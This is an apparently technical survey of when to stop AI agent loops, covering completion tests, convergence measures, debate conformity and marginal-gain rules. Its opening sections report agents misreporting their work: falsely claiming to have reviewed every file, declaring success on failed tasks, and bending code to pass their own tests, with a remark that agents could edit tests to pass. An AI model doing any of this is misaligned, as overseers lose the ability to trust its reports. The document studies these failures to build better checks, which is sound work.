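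Agents also misreport simpler facts, such as which files they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

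Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with records of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that a controller can usually act on a report that the work is unfinished without checking it, and check only claims of completion.

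When an agent stops, the controller needs to know whether it is claiming success or failure. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, has the agent end by calling a `done` function that includes this claim. Across three agent set-ups, agents falsely claimed success in 15.0% to 34.2% of their failed attempts.

### External completion tests

An agent asked to recheck its own work may only become more confident in a wrong answer. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete and the feature worked. When the developer tried it, it failed with an error because the database lacked a required column.

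The usual remedy is a completion test that the controller runs when the model stops calling tools. The loop ends if the work passes. Otherwise, the controller sends the failures back to the model and continues until the work passes or the loop reaches a hard cap. For agents that repair computer systems, Cemri and colleagues recommend evidence from outside the model, such as a cleared alert, and exit conditions written in ordinary code.

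Tests only catch errors in the behavior they cover. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, an agent built a web page layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only two public tests covered that type of layout, compared with 22 hidden tests. Even a large set of tests can miss a mistake in the last step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but the request it was meant to update tracked a different copy of the code.

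Tests that the agent writes are even weaker, because they can repeat its misunderstanding. One agent in Zeng and colleagues' study reversed two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although this contradicted the specification in its workspace. Successful agents more often compared their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program. The controller should also keep its test where the agent can't edit it, since the agent could otherwise pass without doing the work.

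A test can also reject good work. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, in which reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. A loop that must pass such a test could keep changing a correct program until it reaches its cap. The read-only folder causes the same problem, since no amount of work will make the test pass. The controller therefore needs a way to defer to a person as well as to declare success.

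Many tasks, such as writing a report, have no conclusive test of whether the result is good, but the controller can still check parts of the process. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in the agent's tool results. A controller could apply the same check before accepting a review and send the agent back to any files it had skipped. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have opened every file, but an agent could still pass by reading a single line of each.

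## Stopping when successive answers stop changing

If a task has no conclusive completion test, the controller can still use a convergence rule, which ends the loop once new rounds no longer change the answer much. Such a rule takes little compute because the controller doesn't have to judge whether the answer is good. Its main weakness is that, without that judgment, the loop can stop on a bad answer.

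### Measuring change

If a task ends in a number or a choice among options, the controller can extract that part of each reply and stop once it has stayed the same for a set number of rounds. The controller should first convert the answers to a standard form, so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as the same. In a debate between models, the controller can look for a stable majority, which means the same answer gets more than half the votes in successive rounds. Three models that answer A, A and B twice in a row have a stable majority for A, even though one model still disagrees.

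An exact match is too strict for longer texts. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. At the default setting, 6% of the abstracts never came back unchanged. All of them passed a looser test, which required an edit distance below 2% of the text's length and a change in word count below 3%, for two revisions in a row. On average, the stable stretch began about 2.4 revisions in, compared with 4.7 for the first exact repeat.

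Counting edits can still mislead, because a paraphrase may change most of the characters and keep the meaning. Semantic distance is meant to solve this. A separate model turns each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. If *e*ₜ is the embedding of the draft in round *t*, the semantic distance is

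*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁).

The controller counts a round toward the patience window if *d*, the distance between successive drafts, is below a threshold. It should compare only real drafts, since the distance between two copies of a placeholder is zero.

A similarity threshold that suits one embedding model may not suit another. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested several models on pairs of sentences that people had rated almost unrelated. Most models gave these pairs similarity scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave them scores between 0.6 and 1. A developer therefore has to set the threshold on sample runs with the embedding model that the loop will use.

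### A worked example and the order of the checks

Shrivastava uses a threshold of 0.06 and a patience window of two rounds. On the question about cypress and ajuga, the loop went as follows:

| Round | Distance from previous draft | Consecutive rounds below 0.06 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | continue |
| 2 | 0.144 | 0 | continue |
| 3 | 0.027 | 1 | continue |
| 4 | 0.007 | 2 | stop |

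The rule needs two distances, so it can never stop a loop before round three.

In the full version, the controller runs four checks after each round, in this order:

1. Has the critic approved the draft?
2. Has the distance stayed below the threshold for two rounds?
3. Has the judge's quality score failed to rise since the previous round?
4. Has the loop reached its cap on rounds?

The first "yes" ends the loop. Shrivastava writes that the loop stops only when the answer has stopped both changing and improving, but in the published code either condition is enough. *AstroReview* (2025), which describes a system that reviews and improves proposals for telescope time, requires both conditions, so its loop doesn't end early if only one is met by chance. It stops when successive drafts have a similarity above 0.90 and their scores differ by less than one point, or after three rounds.

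Of the four checks, only the last one, the cap, guarantees that the loop will end whatever the models write. The controller adds one to its count each round, and no setting can switch the cap off, so the loop can't run past it.

An earlier version of Shrivastava's project made the stronger claim that each revision is a contraction, a mathematical operation that always brings two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Repeating a contraction leads to a single end point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that language models behave this way. In the tests, distances fell on average, but they fell at every step in only about 5% of the runs.

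### What the distance rule saved

Shrivastava tested the rule on 60 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, served as writer, critic and judge. Shrivastava generated all six rounds once for each question and applied every stop rule to the same saved drafts, so differences between the rules' results could not come from random variation in the writing. Running all six rounds took an average of 11,070 tokens per question, and the final drafts scored 0.670 out of 1.

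| Stop rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance below 0.06 twice | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| Critic's approval | 6.0 | no change | 0.000 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |
| All four checks, with scoring every round | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Best-scoring round, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | 170% more | +0.115 |

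The distance rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality, but a cap of three rounds saved more and scored about the same. About 80% of the distances were below the threshold, so the rule usually stopped the loop soon after it could, much as a fixed cap would. A convergence rule is more useful when some tasks need far more rounds than others.

Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the critic almost never approved a draft before the sixth round. Among the rules that could respond to the drafts as they were written, using all four checks gave the shortest loops, but those loops also used the most tokens. The judge's calls raised token use from about 1,850 per round to about 10,600. A stop check reduces total token use only if it uses fewer tokens than the rounds it saves, and the judge's calls used several times as many as the writing.

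One draft did as well as six. It scored 0.030 higher, which may be chance, but it passed a stricter test that ruled out a loss of more than 0.02. The distance rule had almost the same average score as the baseline but failed that test because the judge's scores varied too much. The later drafts converged without getting better.

Returning the highest-scoring draft for each question, which was often not the last, would have added 0.115 to the average score. Part of this gain is probably noise, because the same noisy judge both picked the drafts and measured the gain. If the six drafts were equally good and the judge's scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would still exceed the average by about 0.115.

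The results may also differ with a stronger model or a longer task. HotpotQA answers are short, and a single draft based on the right passages can often answer the question. For the GPT-5.5 abstracts, a Gemini model acting as judge preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision in all ten cases it examined. That supports revising more than once, if the judge's preferences are reliable. It doesn't show that ten revisions were necessary, because the judge did not evaluate the versions in between.

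### Oscillation

Some loops keep alternating between two drafts instead of settling on one. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row. Each version differed from the one before it but closely resembled the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini, for example, changed "serves as a safeguard" to "acts as a protection" and then changed it back. The pattern persisted when the researchers switched between models or prompts, and also appeared when they asked for polishing instead of paraphrasing.

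A rule based on edits can run to its cap in such a loop, because the wording keeps changing. A rule based on semantic distance usually handles this case well, because both versions mean much the same. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) tracked drafts by their embeddings, which may be why it found that repeated paraphrasing settled down without oscillating. The instructions matter too. The GPT-5.5 abstracts showed no lasting oscillation, and their prompt told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be.

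Oscillation does more harm when the versions differ in substance. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in short C++ programs without seeing earlier versions. In many loops, the models kept adding and removing the same changes, and in some, the program alternated between correct and broken.

The models kept reporting bugs in correct programs. In one set of runs that started from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one edit at a time. A round broke a correct program 29.3% of the time and repaired a broken one 6.2% of the time. At those rates, another round raises the share of correct programs only if fewer than about 17% are already correct.

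A controller can detect cycles of any length by storing a hash or other fingerprint of each version and stopping at the first exact repeat. If the wording varies slightly from cycle to cycle, the controller can compare each draft with the one two rounds back as well as the previous one. With either method, it still needs a test to choose which version to keep. Otherwise, if the program alternates between working and broken, a cap of ten rounds may return the working version and a cap of eleven the broken one.

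### Slow drift below the threshold

A draft can also keep moving in steps too small for the rule to count. If two successive revisions each have a distance *d* and move the embedding in the same direction, the distance between the first and last drafts is

4*d* − 2*d*².

With *d* = 0.05, both steps fall below a threshold of 0.06, but together they move the draft by 0.195, more than three times the threshold. The controller would stop and report convergence while the text was still changing steadily. A longer patience window wouldn't help, because every further step would also fall below the threshold. After five such steps, the embedding would be roughly at a right angle to its starting direction.

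Language models tend to push texts in a common direction when they revise them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays revised by people with the same essays revised by GPT-5-mini. The model made large shifts in meaning, in closely aligned directions, even when the instructions asked for minimal edits, while the human revisions made smaller and more varied shifts. The comparison covers only one revision per essay, so it makes it plausible that drift accumulates over repeated revisions but doesn't measure it.

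Tacheny measures drift by comparing each draft with both the previous one and the original. A controller can do the same with almost no extra computation, since it already has the embeddings. If the latest draft is close to the previous one but far from the draft at the start of the patience window, the text is still drifting. A large distance from the original is harder to interpret, because a good revision of a poor draft may also be far from it.

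### Small edits that reverse the meaning

A more serious problem with semantic distance is that embeddings respond weakly to negation. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation using nine embedding models, and the similarities ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. With at least six of the models, the distance was below 0.06, so the two sentences would have counted as equivalent under Shrivastava's threshold. With eight of the nine, a paraphrase was less similar to the original sentence than the negation was.

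The problem gets worse in longer texts, because changing one word has less effect on the whole. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a long sentence about research grants that may be available. Adding "very well" after "may" produced a similarity of 0.96, while negating one version of the sentence produced 0.98. In a loop, a draft could switch from recommending a treatment to advising against it, and the controller would count that round as a sign of convergence.

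Using a language model to compare the drafts doesn't fully solve this. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) made one small change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the new passage still meant the same as the original. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. In one passage it approved, its explanation described the change of meaning as minor.

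Wrong approvals fell sharply when the prompt gave the judges a short checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency and similar points. DeepSeek's fell to 1 of 78, but Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. The rewording sometimes changed other things too, so not all of the increase came from judges overlooking the planted edit.

The simplest protection is an exact comparison of the parts of the answer that matter most. A controller can have the writer put its conclusion, figures and recommendation in separate fields, and reset the patience window whenever one of them changes. It can use semantic distance for the rest of the text, where a small change is less likely to matter.

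### Agreement on a wrong answer

In a debate, the usual convergence rule is to stop when all the models agree. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models debate 4,158 multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and 469 of those debates (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. When a debate stopped early because all the models agreed, the answer was right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% in law.

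Agreement between models that read one another's answers is weaker evidence than agreement they reach independently. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three identical models with groups whose models reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's. After twelve rounds, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups that reconsidered separately. A three-round debate raised accuracy over a simple vote on the first answers by at most about one percentage point, and it produced 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more unanimous wrong answers than separate reconsideration.

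Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters. If ρ is the correlation between the models' errors, three voters count as

3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. This gives three when the errors are unrelated and one when all three models are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate the figure was between 1.02 and 1.07, so the second and third models added almost no independent evidence. These were small models, with about 8 to 10 billion weights.

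The collapse can happen in a single round, even among different models. In Shu's *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven models from seven providers judged whether programs were correct. Among 291 programs that Shu could follow through every round, unanimity rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one exchange, while accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the exchange, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 programs, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

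Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. Shu found that asking the models to reconsider, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of it. Showing the others' verdicts without their reasons brought that share to 91.5%. When Shu displayed random verdicts, 89.5% of the models that changed their verdicts moved toward the random majority.

A second look had a weaker effect in Batra and colleagues' study, where most divided groups stayed divided without debate. Shu's models only had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect", which may have made it easier to converge. Shu also dropped 309 of the 600 programs, mostly harder ones, because at least one model gave an unreadable reply in some round.

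*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and showed it three scripted participants who all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. The questions had an unstated middle step, such as identifying Spain before naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. In three of the four models, Ni and Zou found clear traces of that step in the model's internal activity even after it had adopted the majority's answer. This suggests that stated agreement can overstate how far the models really agree, though it doesn't prove that the model still believed its first answer.

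The context supplied by the controller also affects conformity. When Ni and Zou replaced Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer with "(answer submitted)", the model's conformity rate rose from 8% to 89%. A controller that trims old messages to save tokens could therefore produce agreement by removing each model's earlier answers from its context.

Conformity helps when a model that is wrong gives way to a majority that is right. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that more answers changed from correct to incorrect than the other way round. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tries to separate helpful from harmful conformity by training models to choose which participants to rely on. On a set of school mathematics problems, models that were right gave in to a wrong majority 43.3% of the time in standard debate, compared with 12.5% after the training. The trained models also accepted a correct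 majority more often when they were wrong.

Skipping the debate may be simpler. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared teams of ten identical small models that debated with teams whose members corrected their own work separately. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. The debating teams also voted down correct answers that some of their members had found. In the worst case, the share of problems that at least one member got right was 32.3 percentage points higher than the share the vote got right. Some of that gap is luck, since ten scattered guesses at a four-option question will often include the right answer.

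If a developer uses debate, the controller should save the first round of answers and run any outside check on those. Shu tried replacing one of the seven votes with the result of running part of each program's test suite. Changing one of seven votes can change the outcome only when the vote is split four to three. Before the debate, the replacement corrected the majority on two programs and made none wrong, but after one round of debate it changed no outcomes.

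## Stopping when another round is not worth its cost

A convergence rule ends a loop when the answer stops changing. A developer who wants to limit spending may prefer to end it when the expected improvement from one more round, called the marginal gain, is not worth what the round costs.

### The marginal-gain rule

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TUMIX*, give the rule in a general form. If *A*ᵣ is the accuracy after round *r*, the marginal gain is

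Δᵣ = E[*A*ᵣ₊₁ − *A*ᵣ | signals up to round *r*],

which is the average improvement to expect from the next round, given everything the controller has seen so far. The controller stops at the first round where

Δᵣ ≤ λ × (cost of another round).

Here λ is the price the developer puts on compute, expressed as the accuracy that each extra dollar has to buy.

In a hypothetical loop, each round costs $0.04 and the developer wants at least 50 percentage points of accuracy per dollar, so each round has to add at least 2 points.

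| After round | Expected accuracy (invented) | Expected gain from the next round | Required gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 8 points | 2 points | continue |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 points | 2 points | continue |
| 3 | 71.5% | 1.5 points | 2 points | stop |

A fourth round would still have raised accuracy to 73%. The developer just doesn't consider 1.5 points worth four cents.

The controller has to estimate a round's gain before running it, because it can measure the gain only after spending the money. A simpler rule is to stop once a round gains less than 2 points. Under that rule, the controller in this example would pay for the fourth round and then stop. The rule also relies on the next round resembling the last one, which it often doesn't.

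On a live task, the controller has to predict how much another round would improve the answer, using signals such as a test score, the agreement among several models or the margin between the two most popular answers.

### Turning the rule into a score threshold

Predicting how much another round will add is easiest when a program can score each draft. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, models rewrote programs so that they used less time and memory. Each program scored between 0 and 1, with 0 for failing its tests. The researchers ran ten rounds on each of 50 tasks and fitted a curve that predicts the next score from the current one. The higher the current score, the less the next round was likely to add.

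If the gain always shrinks in this way and the controller keeps the best program so far, the optimal rule is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that stays the same in every round. At that threshold, the expected improvement from another round, converted into dollars, equals the cost of the round. The controller only needs to look one round ahead, because no later round has a higher expected net gain than the next one.

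A round cost about 1 cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.25 cents with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If a developer valued a rise in quality from 0 to 1 at 10 cents, another round would be worth running only if its expected gain was above 0.1 with Haiku or 0.025 with Flash-Lite. On 50 new tasks, using this threshold to decide when to stop balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models tested. The best fixed number depended on how much the developer valued quality.

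The calculation is simpler still when each round is a fresh attempt instead of a revision. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats this case as the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best one. If *X* is the score of a new attempt and *c* is its cost in the same units, the person should stop once the best score reaches the value *v* for which

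E[max(*X* − *v*, 0)] = *c*.

Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and an attempt costs the equivalent of 0.02. The left side is then (1 − *v*)²/2, so *v* is 0.8, and it takes five attempts on average to reach it. In practice, the distribution of scores is hard to know and may differ from task to task.

### Fifteen agents sharing answers

TUMIX has no test score to rely on. It runs one model as 15 agents with different instructions and tools, some able to run code and others to search the web. In each round after the first, every agent reads the question and all 15 answers from the previous round, then answers again. Chen and colleagues tested it on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields; GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions; and 60 AIME problems.

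On HLE, the rounds went as follows:

| Round | Average accuracy of the agents | Gain over previous round | Questions at least one agent got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | – | 51.9% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 7.6 points | 44.2% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 1.7 points | 43.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 1.3 points | 37.0% |
| 5 | 32.2% | 0.5 points | 34.9% |
| 6 | 32.4% | 0.2 points | 33.9% |

The average rises and then levels off, while the last column falls every round, because the agents converge on one answer and drop others that were right. By round six the gap is only 1.5 points, so even a perfect method of choosing among the 15 answers would add very little. AIME followed the same pattern. On GPQA, average accuracy rose in the second round and then declined.

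The user receives the answer with the most votes, so the real gain from early rounds is smaller than it appears in the table. In the first round, when the agents still disagree, a vote already does better than picking an agent at random. Developers should therefore measure marginal gain on the answer the loop would return.

The controller uses a judge model to decide when to stop, but only from the second round on. When Chen and colleagues let the judge stop the loop after one round, it was overconfident and accuracy fell. With the two-round minimum, the loop kept its accuracy using 49% of the model calls, including the judge's, and about 46% of the tokens.

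Chen and colleagues also tried stopping when the majority answer stayed the same for two rounds. In their results, this rule was as accurate as the judge, although they describe it as worse. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, both rules averaged 72.3% over the three benchmarks, so the judge's advantage is its lower cost.

The judge is told to check whether the answers show a clear consensus, and is discouraged from stopping before round three. It doesn't estimate the marginal gain from another round, but consensus is a reasonable substitute. The agents sometimes agree on a wrong answer, but once all 15 have settled on it, another round of reading one another's answers is unlikely to correct it.

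### How quickly code repair levels off

Many developers guess at a limit of three or five repairs. In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) tested that habit on four published tools and a basic chat loop, allowing up to ten repairs each. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. The three models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o-mini, were all low-cost.

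Most of the gains came in the first three or four repairs, but the tools differed widely. The table gives the average percentage increase in completed tasks over the previous step, for four of the six set-ups:

| Set-up | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop, writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| CASCADE, writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
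| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests withheld at first | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in first prompt | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

These are relative increases, so they can be very large for a tool that starts with few successes. A rise from 8% to 78% of tasks would be an increase of 875%. The marginal-gain rule should use the difference in percentage points instead, because that is what the developer is paying for.

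The table can still show what a cap of three repairs would lose. Compounding the average increases for repairs four to ten suggests that the basic loop completes about 26% more tasks with ten repairs than with three. For OpenCodeInterpreter with the tests in its first prompt, the increase is about 0.5%.

The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter differ mainly in when the model sees the tests. If it sees them before writing any code, the first repair has much less to fix. Within each tool, the curves had similar shapes for all three models, so Kiecker and colleagues concluded that the design of the feedback matters more than the model. They didn't repeat every run, so small differences may be due to chance. Stronger models may also need fewer repairs.

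The levelling off happens partly because a task leaves the loop as soon as it passes its check, so later repairs face only the tasks that earlier ones couldn't fix. This exit also prevents later rounds from breaking finished work. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) removed the exit for small code models and forced three more rounds on every program. In one set-up, the number of programs fixed minus the number broken was −6, −7 and −22. With the exit in place, the total number of solved problems rose with each round.

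### Where twelve rounds help or hurt

The value of another round varies as much by kind of work as by tool. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran four models for 12 rounds on 50 problems each in scientific ideas, code and mathematics. After the first round, the model received only its own previous output and a short instruction, such as "make it better" or "elaborate on each step", without the original problem. These conditions are harsher than those in most working loops.

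On coding problems, the best models did best in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of problems in that round, but its pass rate fell close to zero by the fourth when later rounds told it to make the code faster. Under vague instructions, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. A model that can't see the specification has little to stop it from changing what the program does.

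In mathematics, by contrast, most new correct solutions appeared between rounds 8 and 12. Averaged over the different instructions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9% to 40.5%, and Claude from 32.4% to 45.2%. Llama reached about 82% in the last round when asked to elaborate on each step, but stayed near 20% when asked for an alternative method. A Gemini model graded these answers against the reference solutions.

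For ideas, the value of another round depended on the goal. One idea about mapping ocean currents with small sensors became a proposal for quantum-entangled organisms by round three. The judge's originality score rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while its feasibility score fell from 5 to 1. A controller would have run those two extra rounds if it counted only originality, but stopped after the first round if it counted feasibility. So the developer has to decide what counts as a gain before the rule can work.

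### Learning when to stop searching

A developer with many past tasks can train a separate model to predict the gain from another round. *Stop-RAG* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2025) does this for retrieval loops, in which a model searches for documents, reads them and decides what to look up next. Another search may find the missing fact, but it may also bring in irrelevant text that confuses the model.

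The training works in four steps:

1. The loop runs for the full ten rounds on each training question, with no early stopping.
2. At each point along the way, the model writes eight answers from the documents found so far, and a program scores them against the correct answer.
3. A small network learns to predict two values from the question and documents: the score from stopping now and the best score from continuing.
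4. On a new question, the controller stops when the value of stopping exceeds the value of continuing by a set margin, which the researchers tuned on separate questions.

Because the network is trained on complete runs, it can learn that two unproductive searches often come before a useful one. A network trained only on whether the current answer is right would not learn this.

Park and colleagues compared three rules in their own retrieval loop, using 1,000 test questions from each benchmark:

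| Rule | MuSiQue: exact answers | MuSiQue: average rounds | 2WikiMultihopQA: exact answers | 2WikiMultihopQA: average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ten rounds | 34.5% | 10.0 | 64.9% | 10.0 |
| Model decides when prompted | 34.2% | 7.6 | 64.9% | 5.0 |
| Stop-RAG | 36.8% | 8.6 | 68.2% | 5.1 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, Stop-RAG used almost the same number of rounds as the prompted model, but its accuracy was 3.3 percentage points higher because it was better at choosing which questions to keep working on. The gains were much smaller with CoRAG, an existing system with a model specially trained for retrieval. On HotpotQA, Stop-RAG scored 54.7% with CoRAG, slightly below the 55.0% for always running ten rounds.

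The predicted values leave out the cost of a round, so Stop-RAG as trained is optimized only for answer quality, and any savings are a side effect. To apply the full marginal-gain rule, a developer could subtract the cost of each extra round from the value of continuing. Collecting the training data is a bigger obstacle, because it requires many full-length runs on questions with known answers.

### Plateaus before a late breakthrough

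The marginal-gain rule is most likely to fail when progress stalls and then resumes. *GameAnything* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents that added new content to existing games. A critic played each result, and the agent then revised it. After one round of revision, scores had risen by 0.8 points out of 100 for Qwen3.8-Flash and 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and neither gain was statistically significant. After three rounds, the gains were 14.8 and 7.6 points. A controller that required a gain of at least 2 points from the previous round would have stopped both agents after the first round, before most of their improvement.

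Some of the late improvement may come from the extra time and saved lessons available in later rounds. On 98 of the 125 tasks, the first revision lasted 40 minutes and had no access to lessons from earlier work, while later revisions lasted 60 minutes and did. Whatever the cause, a small gain in one round was a poor predictor of the gain in the next.

A stall can last much longer. In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), leading agents designed training data for another model, saw how it scored and tried again. In one run on AIME problems, the score stayed below 15% for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%. But in another run, on tasks in a computer terminal, the agent reached its best score after spending about $90, then spent another $97 without beating it. A patience window short enough to save that $97 might well have ended the AIME run before its score jumped.

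Of the 24 runs, 23 continued after reaching their best score. Eighteen of those ended on a lower score and five matched it. These figures make the agents look worse at stopping than they were because, by definition, no later attempt can beat the best one, and the agents had no information at the time showing that they had already reached it.

Plateaus also depend on the search method. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B had a longer plateau and fewer late improvements under one method for searching among engineering designs than under another. A patience window tuned on one loop may therefore be wrong for another loop that uses the same model.

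When progress stalls, a controller can change what the next round does before deciding to stop. *AutoRL* (2026) describes agents that supervise the training of a small model and adjust its settings. Accuracy stayed below 30% for a long time, then reached 41.6% after the agents intervened. In a writing or coding loop, the controller could change the instruction, add new evidence or switch to another model.

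Switching models can be cheaper than further rounds even when those rounds would help. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three rounds, for a total of $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt for $0.26. The marginal-gain rule compares another round only with stopping, so a developer should also check what the same money would buy from another model.

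### Noisy scores and expensive judges

A judge's score can fall even when the answer has improved. Suppose a revision raises a draft's true quality by 0.02, and the judge's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the new draft will score lower than the old one about 39% of the time. A rule that stops at the first decline would therefore end many loops that were still improving. Scoring each draft four times and taking the average reduces the figure to 29%, but requires four times as many judge calls.

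That cost can cancel the savings, as it did in Shrivastava's loop. Suppose a loop would run *N* rounds without a judge and *n* rounds with one, at a cost of *c* per round and *j* per judgment. If the judge scores every round, it saves money only when

*n*(*c* + *j*) < *Nc*.

A judge that runs after every round and cuts a loop from six rounds to three saves compute only if each judge call uses less compute than a round. TUMIX easily meets this condition because it makes one judge call for every 15 agents.

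The controller can save money by skipping the judge in rounds where it would never stop, such as those before a set minimum number of rounds. It can also use a cheaper judge. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compares judges that write out their reasoning with models that produce only a score, and finds the score-only models attractive when compute is limited, because the compute they save can be used to generate more candidate answers.

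*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking partial solutions less often sometimes improved accuracy on AIME problems for the same compute. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) recommends that, as a budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks. Both studies concern choosing among many candidate solutions, but a refinement loop also has to divide its budget between writing solutions and checking them.

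### Keeping the best answer so far

If the controller saves the best draft and returns it at the end, a bad round wastes money but doesn't spoil the result, which changes the marginal gain from another round. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next round has a 30% chance of raising the score by 10 points, a 50% chance of lowering it by 10 and a 20% chance of leaving it unchanged. If the loop returns the latest draft, the expected gain is −2 points, so the round isn't worth running even for free. If it returns the best draft, the losses don't count and the expected gain is +3 points, which may justify the cost.

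Keeping the best version requires scores that the controller can compare across rounds, so every draft should get the same tests, or the same judge with the same instructions. When the score comes from running code, this approach is usually safe, provided the tests cover what matters.

Keeping the highest-scoring draft is much riskier when the score is a judge's opinion. On one mathematics problem in Javaji and colleagues' study, Claude gave the wrong answer, 15, in the second round, the right answer, 14, in rounds three to six, and then 15 again until the end. The judge gave the reasoning 7 out of 10 in the first two rounds, when the answer was wrong, and at most 6 when it was right. A controller that kept either the highest-scoring draft or the last one would have returned a wrong answer. The problem gets worse if the writer learns to raise its score without improving the answer.

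A draft can get the top score by luck, even on an accurate test. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, the best version scored 64% on a set of science questions during the search but only 52% when they evaluated it again on the same set. A controller can reduce this error by scoring the top few drafts again and choosing among them using only the new scores.

For an agent that edits files, the controller also has to save the full state of the work after each round, because the best version may depend on several files that later rounds changed. The controller cannot undo effects outside the loop, such as a payment.

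The controller must also choose which draft the next round revises. Starting from the best one prevents damage from building up, but it can block changes that lower the score before they improve it, such as reorganising a program so that its tests fail for a round or two. A controller can allow a few rounds of these changes on a separate copy and return to the saved best draft if the score doesn't recover.

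## Statistical tests for when to stop or hand over to a person

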